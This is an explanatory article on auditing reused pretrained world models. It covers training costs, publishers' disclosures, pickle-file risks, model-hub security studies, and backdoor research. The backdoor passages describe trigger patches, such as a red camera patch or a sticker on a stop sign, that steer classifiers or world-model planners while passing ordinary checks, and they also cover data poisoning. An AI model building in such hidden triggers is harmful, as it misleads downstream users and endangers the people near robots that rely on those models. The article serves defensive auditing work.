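# Provenance and Auditing of Reused Pretrained World Models

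## What is a pretrained world model, and what would it mean to audit one?

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what would happen next, given what a robot, car or game-playing program currently observes and an action it might take. Engineers want such simulators because practice in the physical world is slow and can injure people and damage equipment, while a mistake in a simulator wastes only computing time. A pretrained world model is one that somebody has already trained, usually on a large, general collection of video or recorded behaviour. Other people download it as a checkpoint, which contains the model's saved parameters and the files that load them. The publisher releases the checkpoint, and downstream users build systems on it.

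The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, traces the term through several fields. Reinforcement-learning researchers use it for a model of how states follow from actions. Computer-vision researchers often use it for a generator of video or 3D scenes, and researchers who build language agents use it for a text simulation of a website or a social setting. Robotics and driving researchers mostly use the first two senses.

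### The parts of a world model

A world model for control usually starts with an encoder, which compresses an observation $o_t$ (the camera image at time $t$, say) into a latent state $z_t$. The latent state is a list of numbers that keeps what helps prediction and drops much of the rest. A dynamics model then takes the latent state and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next latent state:

$z_t = e(o_t)$

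$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$

The dynamics model can run on its own output. It predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, then takes that prediction and a second action to predict the state after that, and so on. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. No new observations enter after the first step, so nothing corrects early mistakes. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) observe in *LeWorldModel* that errors accumulate as the rollout gets longer. Their model is close to minimal. It has 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, and consists of an encoder and a predictor, with no part that scores outcomes.

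*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes a fuller design, DreamerV3. The two equations above simplify it somewhat, because its encoder takes a running memory of earlier steps as well as the current observation, and its dynamics model outputs a probability distribution over next states. DreamerV3 also has a decoder that turns latent states back into images, a reward head that estimates the reward for each predicted state, and a predictor of whether the episode continues.

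Whether the reward head belongs to the world model is partly a matter of definition. Hafner and colleagues include it, while Chu and colleagues treat the reward, policy and planner as separate components that query the model. Under either definition, a downstream user who keeps a supplied reward head adopts the publisher's scoring of outcomes as well as its predictions.

### Latent models and video generators

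World models differ in what they pass to the next component. A latent model passes on latent states. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta describe a latent model that learns by predicting the hidden parts of a video in its own learned representation, without generating pixels. They argue that a model that must produce pixels has to account for unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. DreamerV3 is also a latent model because, although it has a decoder, its controller (the part that chooses actions) learns only from latent states.

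A video generator outputs frames. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) defines a world foundation model as one that predicts the next observation from past observations and a current "perturbation", which may be a robot's action or a text description of some change. Genie, from Google DeepMind, also generates video that responds to actions, and the survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups it with the Cosmos models. The division isn't perfectly clean, since Cosmos compresses video internally before turning it back into frames.

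For an auditor, the obvious difference is that people can watch a video. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 instead represents each frame as a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, about 360,000 unlabeled numbers in all. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026), a security company's preprint, gives this opacity as one reason world models are hard to audit. Watching a video has limits too, because, as Chu and colleagues point out, a model can produce coherent futures that don't respond to the action. For example, footage of a gripper closing on a cup looks just as convincing when the command was to open.

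### Three ways to reuse a checkpoint

Reuse often begins with fine-tuning, which means training a checkpoint further on new data. Training starts from the saved parameters instead of random ones, so it needs far less data than the original run. NVIDIA designed Cosmos as a general model to be fine-tuned into specialised versions. Assran and colleagues took a similar approach with their own model. After pretraining on internet video, they froze the encoder and trained a new action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. For comparison, they also downloaded NVIDIA's open Cosmos weights and fine-tuned them on the same robot dataset with NVIDIA's released code, though they had to adjust the learning rate and noise level. They then used the fine-tuned model to plan for a robot arm. As far as they knew, nobody had reported using a Cosmos model for robot control before.

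A user with a suitable checkpoint can train a policy on the model's rollouts, which the literature calls training in imagination. In DreamerV3, an actor network proposes an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and its reward, and this repeats for up to 16 steps. A critic network estimates the reward beyond that. The actor then shifts towards actions that led to high estimated reward. The rollouts start from recorded observations, but everything the actor learns about the consequences of its actions comes from the model's predictions.

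Hafner and colleagues trained all these networks together while the agent was still gathering experience, so reusing a finished DreamerV3 model is an adaptation of their method. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *When the World Lies*: the user loads the supplied world model, retrains the reward head from scratch for a new objective, and attaches a new actor and critic. They also concede that few public checkpoints come with a complete, reproducible control pipeline, so this practice shouldn't be assumed to be common yet. Once training ends, the actor needs no more rollouts, but the DreamerV3 actor still reads latent states, so the encoder and its memory stay in the deployed system, along with any flaws they have. Maes and colleagues describe the world model as unnecessary at that stage, which isn't true of these two parts of DreamerV3.

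A planner chooses actions without a trained policy. It generates many candidate action sequences, rolls each one forward in the model, and scores each predicted end state, typically by its distance from the latent state of a goal image. LeWorldModel and the robot version of V-JEPA 2 both use the cross-entropy method, in which the planner then samples new candidates around the best-scoring ones and repeats. The robot carries out only the beginning of the final plan before the planner receives a new observation and plans again. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

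Users can also use the model to generate synthetic training data, or to test a policy before running it on hardware. NVIDIA listed both uses in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, but noted that it had no results for them yet. Later, in *Cosmos 3* (2026), it fine-tuned a newer family of models to generate better synthetic data, and in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) it turned one of them, Cosmos3-Nano, into interactive simulators for robots and for driving. NVIDIA adds that showing such a simulator meets downstream needs "still requires independent validation".

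Synthetic data remains after the model that generated it is deleted. Liu and colleagues warn that one poisoned generator can produce many poisoned training examples, and that a policy trained on them acquires the fault without any contact with the original attack. Deleting the generator's checkpoint afterwards would not repair that policy.

Some reuses don't fit these three descriptions. Cosmos 3 can output actions directly, and NVIDIA has released a version fine-tuned as a robot policy, in which the checkpoint itself is the controller.

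### How a faulty model changes a decision

Suppose a planner has to move a gripper to position 10 on a rail and chooses whichever action is predicted to end closest to that goal. A sound model predicts that action A would take the gripper to 8 and action B to 5, so the planner picks A. A faulty model also predicts 8 for A but predicts 9 for B, so the planner picks B and the gripper ends up at 5. The planner's code is the same in both cases, and a reviewer would find that it correctly chose the action with the smaller predicted distance.

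The size of a prediction error is a poor guide to whether it matters. If the faulty model had put B at 7, the cost would have been 3 and the planner would still have picked A. A model that added 10 to both costs would be very inaccurate but would not change this choice. An error matters here if it changes the order of the options, and Liu and colleagues accordingly list "trajectory-ranking integrity" as a security property separate from the accuracy of the predicted dynamics.

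Real planners replan from fresh observations, so they may recover from a one-off error. Replanning helps much less if the model makes the same false prediction at every step.

The example also makes the user's task easier by taking position 10 as given. In LeWorldModel and the robot version of V-JEPA 2, the goal is an image, which the model's own encoder converts into a latent state. A downstream user of such a model may write the cost function, but both quantities it compares come from the checkpoint.

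### Backdoors and triggers

Many faults in a world model will be accidental. For example, if the training data contained few wet roads, the model may predict poorly on wet roads. A backdoor is a fault that someone built in deliberately. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the classic case, the trigger is a small patch on a picture that makes an image classifier output a label the attacker chose.

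A backdoor in a world model has to act indirectly, because a separate controller chooses the action. Riaño and colleagues built checkpoints in which a trigger (by default a red patch in the camera image) moves the encoder's output into a region of latent space that the attacker chose in advance. The attacker also alters the dynamics there, so that the user's own actor training or planning leads to the action the attacker wants. In the gripper example, it is as if the cost of B fell to 1 only while the patch was in view. The attacker never touches the user's controller, data or objective, and the backdoored checkpoints still passed the kind of checks on ordinary data that a user might run before deployment.

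### Four questions for an audit

To audit a checkpoint is to check, from outside, what its publisher claims about it. Parmar recommends data provenance, cryptographic signing and pre-deployment red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) against insiders and supply-chain attackers. It would be easy to read that list as stronger and weaker doses of the same medicine. In fact the measures answer different questions, and an auditor might ask at least four:

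- Is the file unaltered since the publisher released it?
- Who made it?
- From what data, code and earlier models did they make it?
- How does it behave?

The publisher of the faulty gripper model may have introduced the fault itself, through carelessness or on purpose. A user could then confirm that the download's cryptographic fingerprint matches the one on the publisher's website, and that the publisher is the well-known company it claims to be, but the planner would still pick B. Conversely, if a third party re-saves a sound model at lower numerical precision and uploads the copy elsewhere, the fingerprint changes, although the gripper may well go where it should.

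Finding out what a model was made from is harder than finding out who released it, because publishers often build on models made by others. NVIDIA's driving simulator, Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto, descends from Cosmos3-Nano. According to *Cosmos 3*, the main network of Cosmos3-Nano started from the weights of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and its video encoder came from Wan2.2, a video generator. NVIDIA left the encoder's parameters unchanged during training. NVIDIA discloses all of this, so a user can learn which models were reused, but not what went into Qwen3-VL or whether the Wan2.2 encoder has a weakness. The disclosure is also the publisher's own statement, and someone would have to compare it with the weights or with training records to verify it.

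Testing behaviour measures what a user cares about, but the gripper model moves nothing until a controller queries it, so a test result holds for a given controller, task and range of inputs. Riaño and colleagues had to design one attack for actor training and another for planning, which suggests, though it doesn't prove, that a checkpoint could look sound with one kind of controller and fail with the other. A test that never includes the trigger cannot show what the trigger does. A good score also reveals little about a model's origin, since a stolen or mislabelled model can still plan well.

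In practice, the four questions depend on one another. A test report describes one particular file, so a user who wants to rely on someone else's report must first confirm that the download is that same file, which is the question of integrity. If the user then fine-tunes the checkpoint on fifty hours of video from their own robot, the publisher's fingerprint no longer matches, the user becomes one of the model's makers, and the old test results describe only the original checkpoint.

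## Why do downstream users rely on checkpoints they cannot inspect?

Few robotics groups could have trained Cosmos themselves. NVIDIA reports in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* that it trained its first family of Cosmos models on 10,000 H100 graphics processors (GPUs) over three months. If every GPU ran throughout, a single H100 would need 2,500 years to do the same work. That figure is an upper limit for the whole family, so each model took less computing. But even a tenth of that computing would be far beyond the capacity of most university laboratories.

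A developer who wants a pretrained world model downloads a checkpoint. The developer can open the file and see every parameter, but the parameters don't show what footage the model was trained on or where its predictions go wrong.

### What training costs

World models differ enormously in cost. The table sets the two Cosmos releases beside Meta's V-JEPA 2 and the much smaller LeWorldModel.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Computing |
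|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos (2025) | 4 to 14 billion | 20 million hours of raw video, yielding about 100 million clips for pretraining | 10,000 H100 GPUs for three months, for the whole family |
| Cosmos3-Nano (2026) | 16 billion | 348 million video clips and 767 million images in pretraining | 1,024 GB200 GPUs, about 33 trillion tokens |
| Cosmos3-Super (2026) | 64 billion | The same pretraining collection | 2,048 GB200 GPUs, about 20 trillion tokens |
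| V-JEPA 2 encoder (2025) | 1 billion | Over 1 million hours of video and 1 million images | About 7 GPU-years |
| LeWorldModel (2026) | 15 million | Recorded trajectories from a simulated environment | One GPU for a few hours |

The token counts come from *Cosmos 3* and combine two training stages. Tokens are the small units into which the model divides text, images and video. There is no simple conversion between tokens and GPU-years, so the table can't show whether Cosmos 3 took more compute to train than its predecessor. Either way, few outsiders have a thousand of NVIDIA's newest processors available.

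Assran and colleagues estimated that training the V-JEPA 2 encoder on long, high-resolution clips from start to finish would take roughly 60 GPU-years. They used short, low-resolution clips for most of the run and increased the length and resolution only near the end. This cut the GPU time by a factor of 8.4, to about seven GPU-years on A100s, an older processor than the H100. A well-funded laboratory could pay for that, but it probably wouldn't do so just to check Meta's work.

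Almost anyone who does machine learning has enough compute to train LeWorldModel. *UniJEPA* (2026) also describes a world model with a 15-million-parameter version that trains on one GPU in a few hours. A laboratory that trained its own model would still have to record suitable trajectories of its robot or simulator, and the model would cover only that environment.

Downloading a large model doesn't remove all of the expense either. While training the first Cosmos models, NVIDIA needed 20 bytes of memory per parameter: 10 for copies of the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and 8 for the optimiser's running statistics. For the 14-billion-parameter model this gives:

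$14 \times 10^9 \times (10 + 2 + 8) \text{ bytes} = 280 \text{ GB}$

High-resolution training used another 310 GB of memory for intermediate results. An H100 has 80 GB, so continuing training in the same way would require at least eight. Training only a small share of the parameters takes less memory, as does running a finished model. NVIDIA's robot policy built on Cosmos3-Nano, for example, runs on two workstation GPUs.

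### What users take over from the publisher

Fine-tuning is attractive because it requires little additional training. To turn Cosmos3-Super into a specialised image-to-video model, NVIDIA trained it on about 50 billion more tokens, roughly 0.25% of what it had already processed. To make a robot policy, NVIDIA fine-tuned Cosmos3-Nano on DROID, an open dataset with 350 hours of robot-arm recordings. The policy ranked first on three robot-policy leaderboards when NVIDIA submitted it.

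A downstream user could watch all 350 hours of DROID in about nine working weeks and would then know the last stage of training very well. But most of what the policy has learned about how objects move presumably comes from the earlier stages, and the user can't watch any of the data from those.

In the robot version of V-JEPA 2, the encoder is frozen, and a separate predictor with about 300 million parameters learned to predict the effects of actions from 23,000 short robot recordings. A laboratory could retrain the predictor on its own data and inspect every recording. It would still depend on Meta for the billion-parameter encoder, which determines what visual information the predictor receives.

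There is also a technical reason to borrow an encoder, apart from cost. Suppose a laboratory trains an encoder and a predictor together and asks only for accurate predictions. It would then minimise the error

$L = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$

where $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the predicted latent state and $z_{t+1}$ is the one the encoder computes from the next frame. There is an easy way to cheat: if the encoder maps every image to the same list of numbers, the predictor can always be right and the error falls to zero. The model has learned nothing about the world. Researchers call this failure collapse.

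A frozen encoder cannot collapse in this way because training does not change it. Maes and colleagues cite DINO-WM, a world model that learns its dynamics on top of DINOv2, a frozen image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. Their own LeWorldModel avoids collapse without a pretrained encoder. They add a second term to the error that pushes the latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which a constant output can't match. This seems to work less well when the environment has little variety. On the simplest task they tried, in which an agent moves between two rooms, LeWorldModel did worse than both DINO-WM and PLDM, an earlier jointly trained model.

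Other users adopt a whole bundle. A text instruction to one of the first Cosmos video generators involves several models besides the generator:

- a tokenizer, which compresses video into latent states and turns them back into frames
- a text encoder, T5-XXL, which converts the instruction into numbers
- a prompt rewriter, which NVIDIA built on the language model Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct
- a guardrail, which blocks harmful inputs and outputs

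Another model wrote the captions in the training data, and people phrase things differently, so the rewriter converts a user's wording into the style the generator learned from. The generator may therefore receive a different instruction from the one the user typed, and a user who wants to explain a strange prediction has to consider the rewriter too. The tokenizer is hard to replace because the generator learned to work with that tokenizer's latent states. The guardrail is meant to stop harmful content, which doesn't require it to detect when a predicted grasp is physically wrong.

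Some parts of the bundle are also derived from others. A second line of Cosmos models uses a tokenizer that compresses video so heavily that it sometimes distorts the picture. To repair the distortions, NVIDIA added a decoder fine-tuned from its 7-billion-parameter text-to-video model. Users of the second line may not realise that a model derived from a different generator produces the final frames.

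### What publishers disclose

NVIDIA calls Cosmos open-source, and all four projects release code or weights, but their technical papers differ much more in what they disclose about data.

| | Cosmos (2025) | Cosmos 3 (2026) | V-JEPA 2 (2025) | LeWorldModel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Weights under the NVIDIA Open Model License; code | Weights and code under OpenMDW-1.1 | Public code repository | Public code |
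| Named data sources | Nine content categories with percentages, but the training videos' sources are unnamed | Open robot datasets and some others; most pretraining footage comes from unnamed "diverse data sources" | All five sources, with sizes and sampling weights | Four simulated environments |
| Access to the data | Proprietary videos and internet videos, without a list | Five synthetic datasets released; some other sources are public | Publicly available sources | Others can record similar data in the same simulators |
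| Earlier models | T5-XXL; Mistral-NeMo for the prompt rewriter | Qwen3-VL; video encoder from Wan2.2 | Robot version reuses Meta's own encoder | None, learns from raw pixels |
| Evaluation | Tokenizer benchmarks; no results for planning or policy training | Image, video, audio and robot benchmarks | Video benchmarks; robot trials in two laboratories | Simulated control tasks; tests of the latent states |
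| Stated limits | NVIDIA calls the problem "far from being solved" | Rare robotics, driving and warehouse scenes were scarce in pretraining | Large single movements fall largely outside the robot data | Short planning horizons; needs varied data with recorded actions |

The comparison omits file hashes because a hash identifies one particular upload, and publishers who provide one post it beside the download rather than in a technical paper.

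Users can learn little about training data from a percentage alone. According to NVIDIA's list of categories for the first Cosmos release, 11% of the training videos show driving. Someone building delivery vehicles for Norway would also want to know how much of that footage has snow in it, which the list doesn't include.

NVIDIA discloses more about Cosmos 3, including the composition of its 61,300 hours of action data. These recordings pair video with movements, so they matter most for learning what an action does. About 67% of the hours come from a proprietary collection of people using their hands, filmed with head-mounted cameras. Another 16% are NVIDIA's own driving logs, and 7.5% are clips from the pretraining videos for which NVIDIA estimated the camera's movement. Open robot datasets supply the remaining 9% or so, and more than four-fifths of that comes from one source, AgiBot. An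 outsider can therefore examine under a tenth of these hours, and most of what they can examine shows one family of robots.

NVIDIA released five datasets with Cosmos 3, but they contain synthetic scenes that it created to fill gaps, so they don't help anyone check the footage it collected.

Assran and colleagues did much better by naming every source and choosing public ones so that other researchers could reproduce the results. But their paper gives the size of the largest source, a collection of YouTube videos, as 1.6 million hours in a table and 1.4 million in the text. The discrepancy may well have an innocent explanation, such as counting before and after filtering, but it shows that a dataset's name isn't enough to tell users exactly what went into the model.

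### Four obstacles to inspection

If NVIDIA published a complete list of its sources, users would learn a good deal, such as whether the footage included their kind of robot. But this would remove only one of the four obstacles, secrecy.

V-JEPA 2's training data is hard to inspect even though its sources are public. Watching the million hours of video for eight hours a day would take more than 340 years. Meta's researchers didn't watch it all either. To reduce noise in the YouTube collection, such as cartoons and clip art, they used software to compare its scenes with several smaller datasets and select scenes that matched a target mix. To know what the encoder learned from, an outsider would have to obtain the videos and repeat that selection.

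NVIDIA also used models to inspect its data. For the part of Cosmos 3 that answers questions about images and video, it had another model, Gemma-4, score each example from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and correctness. Requiring at least 2 on every scale kept 78% of the examples, while requiring 5 kept only 46%. Stricter thresholds removed some kinds of example far more often than others, most of all those that teach the model to locate an object from a description. A filter like this changes what a model is good at, so users need to know how the data was filtered as well as where it came from.

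Even very large datasets can be inspected in some ways. NVIDIA built a system that lets its own researchers search tens of billions of items for similar content, look at individual samples and find out why one passed or failed a filter. It describes the resulting collection as "searchable, auditable, and continuously improvable". A publisher could in principle let an outside auditor search such a system without handing over the videos. The auditor might then check how many clips show a gripper holding glass, which is more useful than receiving three billion videos.

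Cost is a separate obstacle to the most direct check, which is to retrain the model and compare the results. A laboratory can do this in an afternoon with LeWorldModel, but with Cosmos it would need hardware on NVIDIA's scale as well as NVIDIA's data. Cheaper computing would make the hardware easier to afford, but the laboratory would still need the data.

The remaining obstacle is the unlabeled latent state. Its numbers aren't meaningless, though, and the evidence from LeWorldModel is fairly encouraging.

 

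Maes and colleagues used probes, which are small models trained to predict a known quantity from a latent state. In their test task, Push-T, an agent pushes a block into position. A linear probe's estimates of the block's location had a correlation of 0.986 with the true values. For the block's angle, the correlation was 0.902 with a linear probe and 0.990 with a more flexible one. They also trained a decoder that redrew the scene from a single latent state of 192 numbers.

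Probes have limits as an auditing tool, since someone has to choose the quantity in advance and supply its true values for training. A simulator provides a block's exact position automatically, but with a real robot someone has to measure it. Good results also show only that the information is present in the latent state. When Maes and colleagues decoded predicted futures in a task with a robot arm and a cube, the overall layout survived, but finer details, such as the angle of the arm's tip, did not always. It is unclear whether probes would work as well on V-JEPA 2's robot version, which has nearly 2,000 times as many numbers per frame.

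### How common is reuse today?

Concern about relying on these checkpoints assumes that people build on downloaded world models, a practice that seems to be at an early stage. Riaño and colleagues write that such models "are beginning to be reused" for control, and compare this with the established reuse of image encoders and language models. They also observe that few public checkpoints come with a complete control pipeline. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise describes traditional world models as often specific to one environment or task, and presents general, reusable ones as where the field is heading.

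Assran and colleagues fine-tuned downloaded weights of Octo and Cosmos to compare them with V-JEPA 2. Octo is a robot policy rather than a world model, and its developers had pretrained it on more than a million robot trajectories. NVIDIA used its own earlier model, Cosmos-Transfer2.5, to vary simulated traffic collisions and trained Cosmos 3 on the results. These examples show that reuse is practical, but one is a research comparison and the other involves a publisher with full access to its own models. Neither involves an independent company running a downloaded world model in a product.

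Download counts from a model hub are weak evidence of why users rely on checkpoints they cannot inspect. A hub can count a student's trial run and a factory's deployment as one download each, and it doesn't record what happens to a copy after that.

It's also uncertain how much a user gains from a large model. Assran and colleagues started with a 300-million-parameter encoder trained on 2 million videos, which averaged about 84.2% on six tests of recognising actions and objects. They raised this to 88.2% by combining eleven times as much data, a model more than three times larger, longer training, and longer clips at higher resolution. That gain may be worthwhile, but a user with a narrow task might reasonably choose the smaller encoder. However, recognition tests may be a poor guide to how well a model supports planning.

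LeWorldModel offers a more direct comparison, since Maes and colleagues tested it on control. It beat DINO-WM, which reuses a pretrained encoder, on Push-T and on a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. DINO-WM did slightly better on the cube task, the most visually complex of the four. Maes and colleagues suggest that visual complexity makes it harder to train an encoder from scratch. If they're right, developers will have the most reason to download models for settings such as cluttered kitchens and busy streets, where a wrong prediction can also do the most damage. One narrow result in simulation can't establish that. But Maes and colleagues propose pretraining on large, varied video collections as a next step, because it could reduce the data needed for each new environment. Laboratories that now train their own small models would then have a reason to start from someone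 else's.

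## How does this dependence compare with other pretrained-model supply chains?

In 2017, users of image classifiers were already building on models they couldn't inspect. Training a good classifier took weeks on many processors, so people often paid a supplier to do it, or downloaded a trained network and adapted it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked what a dishonest supplier could do to these users.

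### The BadNets experiments

In their threat model, the supplier can train the network on any data with any settings, or set its parameters by hand. The user tests the network on images the supplier has never seen and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. In one version of the attack, the user commissions the network. In the other, the user downloads it from a public collection and retrains part of it for a new task. This second version is close to what a downstream user of a world model does.

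Gu and colleagues built backdoored detectors of US road signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the detectors classified 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On images without stickers, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, a backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

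For the download version, they took a backdoored US detector, kept the layers that extract visual features, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. They then compared the resulting network's accuracy with that of one made the same way from a US detector without a backdoor.

| Origin of the Swedish network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy with the trigger present |
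|---|---|---|
| Honest US detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US detector, response to the trigger amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

A user who compared the first two networks on ordinary images would have preferred the backdoored one. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract is for the amplified version, which scored about 25 points below the honest network when the trigger was present. Amplification also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to about four points below the honest network's, which a user with an honest network for comparison might have noticed.

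The robot version of V-JEPA 2 also keeps a frozen encoder, so training on clean robot data would not change the encoder's response to a trigger. The Swedish result doesn't show whether such a backdoor would change a robot's actions, although Riaño and colleagues have since built backdoors directly into world models.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained their models. The Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular collection at the time, listed 39 models on a wiki. The weights were usually stored on an outside server, and an entry could include the file's hash, or fingerprint. Twenty-two entries had no hash, and one had a hash that did not match the download. The mismatched entry had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the problem. Gu and colleagues suspected that the author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but a user could not tell such a mistake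 from tampering. They recommended that model collections require digital signatures.

### Code inside model files

A backdoored classifier is harmful because of its parameters. Model hubs also have a more familiar security problem because some model files can run programs.

Python's pickle format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which a small interpreter carries out when a user loads the file. Many of the instructions put a number or a piece of text in place, but some import a function by name, and others call a function with values from the file. A legitimate checkpoint needs these instructions to reconstruct its arrays of parameters. Since the format doesn't restrict which functions a file may call, an attacker can have it call one that runs commands on the user's computer. This happens during loading, so a user who loads a suspicious checkpoint to test it has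 already run the attacker's code.

Weight-only formats remove this risk by leaving out the instructions. Safetensors, which the model hub Hugging Face developed, stores arrays of numbers and the labels needed to read them. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 formats and classed Safetensors as safe from code injection and pickle as vulnerable. It also found no known vulnerability of this kind in GGUF and ONNX, which store a model's structure as well as its weights.

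However, Safetensors protects only the weights file. A model's repository may also contain Python code, which a common loading library will run if the user sets an option to trust it. A downstream user who installs the publisher's software to run a world model trusts the publisher's code in any case.

None of this affects what the model has learned. If Gu and colleagues had saved their road-sign detector in Safetensors, it would have had the same parameters and still misread the stop sign with a sticker on it. The faulty gripper model from the first section would also still have sent the gripper to position 5.

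Language models have the same limitation. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which covers language models that write software, contrasts a model's weights with an AI agent's stored memory. A person can read the memory entry by entry and restore an earlier, clean version, but cannot do either with the weights.

### What studies of public hubs have found

Most recent measurements concern Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. Zhao and colleagues ran a detection system for over three months on a copy of the hub at Ant Group, a financial technology company. The system checked models and dataset-loading scripts for malicious code. Some of the malicious files it found gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, and others stole passwords saved in the browser.

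*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the risky format still is in repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) instead started from models that a public security database had already flagged, and searched for software and other models that used them.

| Study | Sample | Finding | Rate |
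|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Over 705,000 models | 91 malicious models | About 1 in 7,700 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 176,000 datasets | 9 malicious loading scripts | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 popular repositories | 929 contained pickle-based models | 9.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 16,977 flagged models | 3,757 appeared in public code on GitHub | 22.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 16,977 flagged models | 136 served as the base for 419 fine-tuned models | 0.8% |

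These rates measure different things, so combining them would be a mistake. A pickle file is usually harmless. A flag in the security database means that a scanner found something unsafe about the model, which doesn't make the model malicious. The flagged model that appeared most often in code was a Hugging Face test file that developers mainly use in automated tests. The 22.1% is the share of flagged models that somebody's code mentions, and doesn't measure the share of software projects that use one.

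Nguyen and colleagues' findings about what developers do after downloading a model are more worrying. In 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, they found no recurring pattern of code checking a model's hash or origin before loading it. In 48 places, developers had switched on the option to run code from the model's repository. Gu and colleagues saw the same weakness in the Caffe Model Zoo, but the hub in the newer study has tens of thousands of times as many models.

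File scanners can miss malicious files. They also raise false alarms, so users may learn to ignore the warnings. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

Scanners like these look for unsafe code and structure. A backdoored road-sign detector has the same structure as a clean one and needs no malicious code, so it would not appear in any row of the table. The models whose loading code Nguyen and colleagues checked in detail also included none that the database had flagged for backdoors. The low rate of malicious files is therefore some reassurance about malware, but it is almost no evidence of how many models on the hub have hidden learned behaviour.

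The 9.3% figure covers popular repositories of every kind, so the share of world-model checkpoints that use pickle could be higher or lower. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models from NVIDIA, but NVIDIA publishes many kinds of model, so this doesn't show that Cosmos uses the format. A file's extension isn't a reliable guide either. Of 1,266 suspected pickle files without a valid scan result, 580 turned out not to need pickle. The practical course is to check each file in a release, including the tokenizer and any adapters, before loading it.

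### What world models have in common with other checkpoints

World models are expensive to train, the same economic pressure that made image classifiers vulnerable in 2017. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) report that NVIDIA used 4,096 H100 processors to train Cosmos-Predict2.5, a later model in the Cosmos line. They infer that robot developers will probably use public models instead of training their own. Public weights also help attackers, who can prepare an attack on their own copy of the model.

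Faults can pass from one model to the next, and some are easier to remove than others. Nguyen and colleagues found that 43 of the 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones were themselves flagged. One flagged sentiment classifier had 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which had moved to Safetensors. The developers of the other 20 could remove the unsafe format by re-saving the weights. A learned backdoor is much harder to remove because re-saving copies it, and in the Swedish experiment even retraining several layers did not disable it.

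The record of these relationships is incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues traced descendants through a tag naming the base model, so their count excludes any descendant without the tag. For reasons like this, they regard their figures as a lower bound.

The supply chains for language models, vision models and world models also overlap somewhat. Cosmos3-Nano, for example, builds on both a vision-language model and a video generator, and a backdoor in either would be a problem for world-model users if it survived NVIDIA's training. The borrowed video encoder is the more obvious concern, because NVIDIA didn't retrain it.

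The overlap also means that world-model users could benefit from security work that isn't aimed at world models. Many software frameworks use the same few functions to download and load models from Hugging Face, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safer defaults in those functions would protect users across frameworks. That would include world-model users who download through those functions.

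### A planner can seek out the model's errors

A planner searches for the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick actions whose outcomes the world model overestimates, whereas an image classifier makes mistakes on the images it happens to receive.

Suppose a world model badly overrates one action sequence in a hundred. A user who tests it on randomly chosen sequences will find sound predictions 99% of the time. Now give the model to a planner that compares 512 candidate sequences, as TD-MPC2, a widely used world-model agent, does in experiments by Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one candidate is overrated is:

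$1 - 0.99^{512} \approx 0.994$

The planner will choose an overrated candidate sequence if it scores higher than every accurately scored one, so an error that affects 1% of sequences could affect nearly every decision.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because similar action sequences tend to share them. TD-MPC2 also starts its search from a trained policy's suggestions, which may keep it near familiar actions. The true figure could therefore be far below 99%. But the direction of the effect is clear, and it gives users of world models, unlike users of a road-sign classifier, a reason to distrust average prediction error.

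Training a policy in imagination has a similar effect, spread over many updates, because the policy also learns to exploit the model's mistakes. Some language-model systems also generate many answers and keep the one that another model scores highest, so this difference depends on how people use a model as well as on its type.

### Safe-looking recordings that become harmful

Language models, like world models, can generate training data for other models. In robotics, Rathbun and colleagues found that a world model can generate dangerous training data even when the model has not been tampered with and the recordings look safe.

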